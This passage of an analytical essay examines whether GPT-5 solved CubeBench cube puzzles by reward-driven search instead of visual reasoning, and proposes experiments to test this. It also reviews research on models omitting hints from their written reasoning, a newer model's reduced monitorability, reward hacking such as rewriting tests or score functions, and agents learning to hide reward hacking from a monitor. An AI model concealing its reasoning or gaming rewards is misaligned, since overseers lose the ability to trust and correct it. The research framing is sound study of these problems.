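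Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, had found a related shortcut. When they trained a small model with a reward for the correct answer and the required format, it learned to write short, uninformative reasoning. This worked on easy training questions but failed on harder ones. Their remedy makes the model describe the image first, then reason, then answer. The training reward is

R = r_a + r_f + 0.1 r_c,

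where r_a rewards a correct answer and r_f the required format. The caption reward r_c is 1 if the language part of the model can answer the question from the description alone, and 0 otherwise.

Xia and colleagues report that the resulting model outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several tests. But the blindfold experiments make it easy to see that even a useless description earns the caption reward if the language part can guess the answer from the question. The model may also fail to use a good description in its later reasoning.

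Similar training might explain the cube run. Rewarding only the answer gives a model no incentive to look when it can succeed without looking, and the habit of not looking could carry over to new tasks. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that the problem begins earlier, because a model that ignores images can do almost as well on the standard training objective as one that uses them.

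The training explanation is plausible but untested for GPT-5. The experiments used small open models that answered questions, whereas GPT-5 wrote programs and received a number after every move. GPT-5 also read the flat map well when it had a solver, so it does not simply ignore images. It may not have needed a special habit, since trying moves and keeping the best is ordinary programming. To test the training explanation, researchers could train two copies of an open model, one with an answer-only reward and one with an added reward for using images, and compare them on the same cubes.

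### What the hidden states contain

A model may take in information and still fail to act on it. Researchers look for such information in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer. They train a probe, usually a simple linear formula, to predict a fact from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states contain the information.

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to three open-weight models in two text-only tasks. In Grid, the agent crosses a five-by-five map with obstacles and sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything the agent has found so far. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that matches a written request. The models often repeated the same actions. Qwen2.5-7B repeated a back-and-forth pattern in 81% of its Grid runs and reached the goal in only 13%.

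The probes recovered the exact 25-cell map from the hidden states 72% to 80% of the time, but the prompt already contained the same information, which makes the result less impressive. The more important probes ranked the available actions. In Grid, the best action left the shortest remaining path on the map known so far. In WebShop, Luo and colleagues compared pairs of products by letting the model continue 40 times from each and averaging the final scores.

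| Task and model | Probe right, model's choice wrong | Probe wrong, model's choice right |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

In at least a third of the decisions, a linear probe could find the better action in the model's hidden states when the model chose a worse one. The probe was trained on correct answers, so it may have learned a ranking that the model never used. Luo and colleagues partly checked this by testing a simple rule that measures distance to the goal but ignores obstacles. In Grid, the probe ranked actions correctly in places where this rule failed, so the hidden states held more than the position of the goal.

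They also changed the hidden states during the run. Pushing them in the direction that the probe read had little consistent effect on the model's choices. A second method worked better: it learned how the hidden states change when the values of the actions change, for example when a free cell becomes blocked, and added a similar change. On 100 new maps, success rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. Only the increase for Qwen2.5-7B is clearly larger than chance would explain, but it suggests that this model's hidden states contained useful information that it wasn't using.

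The same approach could show whether an agent working on the cube misread the image or read it correctly but ignored it. Probes of images need their own control. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) altered spatial information inside vision models, then repeated the test with a blank image. The effect fell from about 0.16 to within 0.04 of zero, which indicates that it came from the picture rather than the wording of the question.

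Outside researchers can't probe GPT-5 because they don't have access to its hidden states. They would have to probe an open-weight model that accepts images instead. For the search in GPT-5's vertex-view run, the log of requests is also more useful than a probe, since the program chose the moves without using an image.

### An experiment for the cube

The missing CubeBench experiment would test true, blank and swapped images, each with the reward on and off. The sticker reward is the best choice because it can also confirm that the cube is solved. The blank image should be a grey picture of the usual size, and the agent should not be told that anything has changed.

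The swapped image should come from a second cube at the same depth that receives every move the agent makes. A fixed picture would reveal the swap because it would not change after a turn. When the reward is on, this setup is the two-cube test, and the experimenters can record which cube the agent solves.

The table shows what four hypotheses predict for the real cube, the one that the reward measures.

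| Hypothesis | Reward, true image | Reward, blank | Reward, swapped | No reward, true image | No reward, blank or swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches by the reward only | Often solved | Same | Same | Rarely solved | Rarely solved |
| Plans from the image only | Often solved | Rarely solved | Solves the other cube | Often solved | Rarely solved |
| Uses the image to choose trials and the reward to check them | Often solved, few moves | More moves | Most moves | Sometimes solved | Rarely solved |
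| Needs a normal-looking image but ignores its content | Often solved | Less often solved | Same as true image | Rarely solved | Rarely solved |

The experiment has to record moves as well as success, because an agent that loses the image may make up for it by searching longer, and success alone then can't separate the first hypothesis from the third. It should also record separately whether the agent found the solution and whether it left the cube solved. GPT-5 planned to check the final image in the vertex-view run, so a swapped image could lead it to undo a correct solution. With the reward off, only the final state should count, since an agent searching blindly can pass through the solution without recognizing it.

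GPT-5 should be tested on both the vertex view, which it failed to read in the solver runs, and the flat map, which it could usually read. Blanking the vertex view may change little simply because GPT-5 can't read it. If blanking the flat map made no difference to its success or its moves, weak vision would be a poor explanation for that result.

The number of cubes depends on how large a difference the experiment has to detect. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number needed in each condition is

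n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table applies if GPT-5 solves half the cubes with the reward and the true image, as it did in the vertex view.

| Aim | Cubes per condition |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 50% to 5% | 12 |
| Detect a fall from 50% to 25% | 55 |
| Detect a fall from 50% to 30% | 91 |
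| Detect a fall from 50% to 40% | 385 |
| Show that two rates near 50% differ by less than 15 points | About 190 |

CubeBench's 20 short cubes are enough to detect the effect of removing the reward, but not a moderate effect of blanking the image. Sixty cubes would be a reasonable start, and could include all twelve at depth 1, to test first turns, and sixteen each at depths 2, 3 and 4. With six conditions and two views, the experiment would take 720 runs and cost about $690 at the average price of GPT-5's original runs. Running the true-image conditions twice would add 240 runs and show how much the results vary by chance.

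Using the same cubes in every condition would make the comparisons more precise. If the true and blank images led to different outcomes on 30% of the cubes instead of 50%, detecting a fall from 50% to 30% would take about 57 cubes, not 91.

Reward-only search is harder to confirm than to reject, because it implies that the success rate will be the same whichever image the agent sees. If GPT-5 solved 30 of 60 cubes with the true image and 30 of 60 with the blank one, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 18 points either way. A team that found no difference in the first 60 cubes would need about 190 cubes in each of the two reward conditions before concluding that the image hardly matters to success.

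## What a solved puzzle says about the agent's reasoning

Researchers give an agent a Rubik's Cube to learn what the agent can do, so a solved cube matters mainly as evidence of the agent's abilities. In the vertex view, the inference would rest on two premises, that the agent's own moves solved the cube and that an agent can solve a cube from corner images only by working out the whole cube from them. The conclusion would be that the agent has this ability and will probably be able to use it on other objects.

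CubeBench's software checks the final state, so a cube reported as solved was solved. Inferring how the agent reasoned is less certain. Gao and colleagues write that in the third tier an agent "must actively explore, aggregate partial views over time" and keep a coherent picture of the cube. That holds when the images are the only source of information about the cube, but a dense reward also provides information about it.

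### How much a success is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the damage. The odds that an agent has an ability, after it solves a cube, are

odds after = odds before × P(solves | has the ability) / P(solves | lacks the ability).

Suppose the odds that an agent can reconstruct the cube from images start at 1 to 1, and that an agent with this ability solves the cube 90% of the time. How much a solved cube changes those odds then depends on how often an agent without the ability solves it.

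| Success rate without the ability | Odds after one solved cube | Probability that the agent has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 100% | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |

The first two rates match GPT-5's results on short vertex-view cubes without a reward and with the sticker reward. GPT-5 probably lacked the ability, since it failed every vertex-view run in which a solver did the planning. The last row describes a thorough search on shallow cubes, where success is no evidence of the ability.

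Gao and colleagues draw their conclusions mostly from agents' failures. They call CubeBench a "first diagnostic stop" before expensive tests in realistic settings, because an agent that can't keep track of one cube is unlikely to keep track of a whole room. Their main results also come from runs without a dense reward, and they note that agents may use the reward to bypass visual reasoning. It would therefore be a mistake to quote GPT-5's 50% result with the sticker reward as a measure of its vision.

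Even when an agent gets no reward, a solved puzzle may not show spatial reasoning. In one published trace, GPT-5 had the full string and no reward. Its first attempt had failed because it assumed the wrong face orientations, so it wrote a program to find the effect of each turn by experiment. The program scrambled the cube, recorded the string before and after a turn, and then undid the moves. After seven trials, each position in the string had a unique sequence of seven colours, and matching the sequences from before and after the turn showed where each sticker had gone. GPT-5 then searched on a simulated cube and found a four-move solution.

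This program relied on its observations throughout, but it represented the cube only as 54 letters and rules for rearranging them. It would have worked just as well with the letters in any other fixed order. Its success is good evidence that GPT-5 can learn a system's rules by experiment, but weak evidence that GPT-5 can reason in three dimensions, which is where its first attempt had gone wrong.

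Gao and colleagues also regard GPT-5's face-view results with a solver as a bypass, because the model treated the image as a grid for a program to parse. But the parser would fail if the image were blank. An agent that solves a puzzle by parsing has still used the image, even if it hasn't shown that it can reason spatially without code. If it searches using only the reward, its success isn't evidence that it used the image.

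A cube solved by reward-only search is still evidence of reasoning. GPT-5 had to realize that it could add rewards together, plan a search around them, and write code that correctly undid thousands of trial moves, because one missed undo would have corrupted every later comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 received the same rewards and gained little from them, so the pass rates reflect a difference in ability, though not in the ability the images were meant to test.

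### Whether to believe the agent's account

In the vertex-view run, GPT-5 stated in its plan that it would use the reward to search up to three moves ahead and look at the cube only at the end, so anyone who read the plan could see the shortcut. The code followed the plan, and the log matches both.

The agreement covers only what GPT-5 did, not why. The plan gives no reason for leaving the image until last, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-5 distrusted its own vision. The published thought is also only the text that the agent wrote for the record, and the trace doesn't include GPT-5's private reasoning.

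Experiments with hints show that a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer multiple-choice questions, then answer them again with a hint pointing to a particular option. When a model switched to that option, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models trained to exploit such hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes and extends the hint experiment.

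Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, using each kind of hint in 5,976 runs. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer.

| Hint | Answers that switched to the hinted option | Share that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
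| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same responses differently gave 82.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here but 39% in the earlier study, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Summaries of the Anthropic study also differ, and *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts that study's acknowledgment rate at "well under 20%".

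Some of the switches were probably coincidences, because the models answered each question only once without a hint. They switched 186 times after the options were reordered, which was the least influential hint. If chance caused as many switches in the first row of the table, the models acknowledged the hint in about half of the switches it caused, rather than 35.5%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also warns that a model may mention a hint that had no influence. Its experiments used small models, and the objection casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the general finding that models often leave out something that influenced their answer.

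GPT-5's thought openly mentioned the reward, even though omissions are common in that kind of text. Young's keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 93% and 0%.

The task may explain the difference. A model can follow a hint in one step, and its answer doesn't depend on the explanation. GPT-5 needed a program to search, and the program had to read the rewards to work. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that exploit flaws in their training rewards. They often reveal the intention when the exploit takes many steps and often omit it when the exploit is direct.

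GPT-5's code would therefore have exposed the search even if its explanation had been misleading. An agent that makes one move at a time, without writing a program, leaves no code to check. It could choose a turn because the last one raised its reward, but explain the choice by mentioning a red sticker. Models may be especially likely to leave a progress reward out of their explanations because it is a helpful hint. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time on logic puzzles but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

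Newer models' reasoning may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

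These findings come largely from tests that told Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. The results make a written plan weaker evidence on its own, but they don't imply that Astra would conceal a reward-only search, which it would have no obvious motive to hide. OpenAI concludes that auditing has to go beyond a model's stated reasoning. For a puzzle agent, auditors can also check the code and the log of moves, and run an image swap.

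### A robot and four valves

Suppose a robot has to stop a leak by closing one of four valves. A camera can show it the labels on the pipes, and a meter measures the leak rate. If turning a valve is harmless, the robot can ignore the labels. It closes one valve at a time, checks the meter, and reopens the valve if the leak continues. This is reward-only search, and it needs at most four trials.

Without the meter, the robot can't tell which valve worked unless it can inspect the leak another way. GPT-5 probably had the same difficulty with vertex-view cubes when it received no reward.

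The method is also less attractive when moves take time. It would still be manageable for four valves, but the vertex-view run took 4,467 moves to apply three useful turns. At ten seconds a move, a robot would need more than twelve hours.

If turning the wrong valve releases scalding steam, even a perfect meter offers no protection, because it shows the result only after the turn, while the labels can be read beforehand. This difference in timing hardly mattered on the cube, because GPT-5 could undo every turn.

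Let closing the right valve be worth 1, turning a wrong one −10, and leaving them all alone 0. A robot that picks a valve at random can expect

0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 10 = −7.25.

If the robot reads the labels and identifies the right valve with probability q, its expected payoff is q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10. This is positive only when q is above 10/11, or about 91%, so a robot that is right nine times in ten should not touch the valves based on a single look. For a cube one turn from solved, where moves were free and reversible, any reading with more than a one-in-twelve chance of being right was worth using.

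The robot could look again and act only when both readings agree. If the readings are independent and errors fall equally on the three wrong valves, both readings are right 81% of the time and agree on a wrong valve about 0.3% of the time. This raises the expected value from −0.1 to about 0.78. In practice, the gain would be smaller because the same glare or camera angle could spoil both readings.

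A cube score obtained with a dense reward is almost no evidence about q, because an agent can solve a cube that is only a few moves from solved without reading any image. The vertex-view run also doesn't show that GPT-5 would turn a dangerous valve without looking, because moves in that run had no penalty and could be undone.

GPT-5's rule-learning program would carry over to the robot somewhat better. It needed about 940 real turns to learn the six faces, assuming it repeated no trials. It could then search without touching the cube, and the same rules apply to any other scramble. But those 940 turns had to be harmless. If the robot's trial moves could do damage, it would need a simulator, a manual or a good view of the labels.

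### Using a reward and hacking one

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving the goal the score is supposed to track. A coding agent does this if it rewrites the tests so that broken software passes.

In the vertex view, GPT-5 instead worked towards a solved cube using a number that the environment offered through its own function. The printed log ends with a gain of 6 and a request for the image. It does not show whether the cube was solved, but the cube very probably was. If the score had stopped at 6 out of 7, only the top corners would have been left to twist, and twisting corners in place without disturbing anything else takes more than six turns. The cube was at most six turns from solved, because it started at a listed depth of 3 and GPT-5 had applied three turns.

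| Behaviour | Progress score | Goal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's vertex-view run | Rises by 6 | Very probably reached | Shortcut in a test of vision, not reward hacking |
| GPT-5 follows the same score with the full string | Hardly moves | Not reached | Poor search, not reward hacking |
| An agent turns one face back and forth where only gains count | Rises without limit | Not reached | Reward hacking |
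| An agent rewrites the function that computes the score | Rises | Not reached | Reward hacking |

The last two rows are hypothetical. CubeBench's reward rules out the back-and-forth trick, and a higher progress score alone does not raise the pass rate.

A benchmark score can still rise without the improvement its users want. If a developer wants better spatial reasoning and judges progress by pass rates with a dense reward, a new model could raise the rate just by writing better search programs. The agent would have completed the task as set, but the higher pass rate would not show that its spatial reasoning had improved.

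### Is ignoring the image a fault?

Gao and colleagues call searching by code "a valid problem-solving strategy in the agentic era", but they consider it crucial to distinguish this strategy from spatial reasoning, and they built the no-code version of the task to do so. The two positions are compatible because an agent can solve the cube by code search without showing that it can reason spatially.

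Ignoring the image could be called a fault, because an agent that ignores available information has nothing to fall back on when the reward stops being helpful. But the image could not have improved a thorough search of a cube only a few moves from solved, and the environment offered the reward openly. The second argument is stronger for the vertex-view run, because the method worked. If there was a fault, it was in using a task with a dense reward to test vision.

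GPT-5's run with the full string and the heuristic reward is harder to defend. The cube was listed at depth 3, and GPT-5 could read its state exactly. Its first search lasted 600 rounds and made 1,210 moves, not counting the trials it undid. Of the program's 30 progress reports, 29 showed a total gain of zero and the other showed a gain of 1. GPT-5 then tried several more searches based on the same reward. It didn't decide until the eighth step to work from the string towards a goal of its own, a white cross on the bottom face, which it completed at once. Following the reward was reasonable at first, but persisting with it for so long was poor judgement because it kept GPT-5 from the goal it was pursuing. These two traces were selected, so they don't show how often GPT-5 persists in this way.

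Developers who regard reward-only search as a fault should be careful how they correct it. Penalizing a model for stating a plan to follow the reward could teach it to stop stating the plan. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which agents under too much optimization pressure learned to hide their reward hacking from a monitor that read their reasoning. Withholding the reward or penalizing each move would discourage the shortcut without giving the model a reason to hide it.
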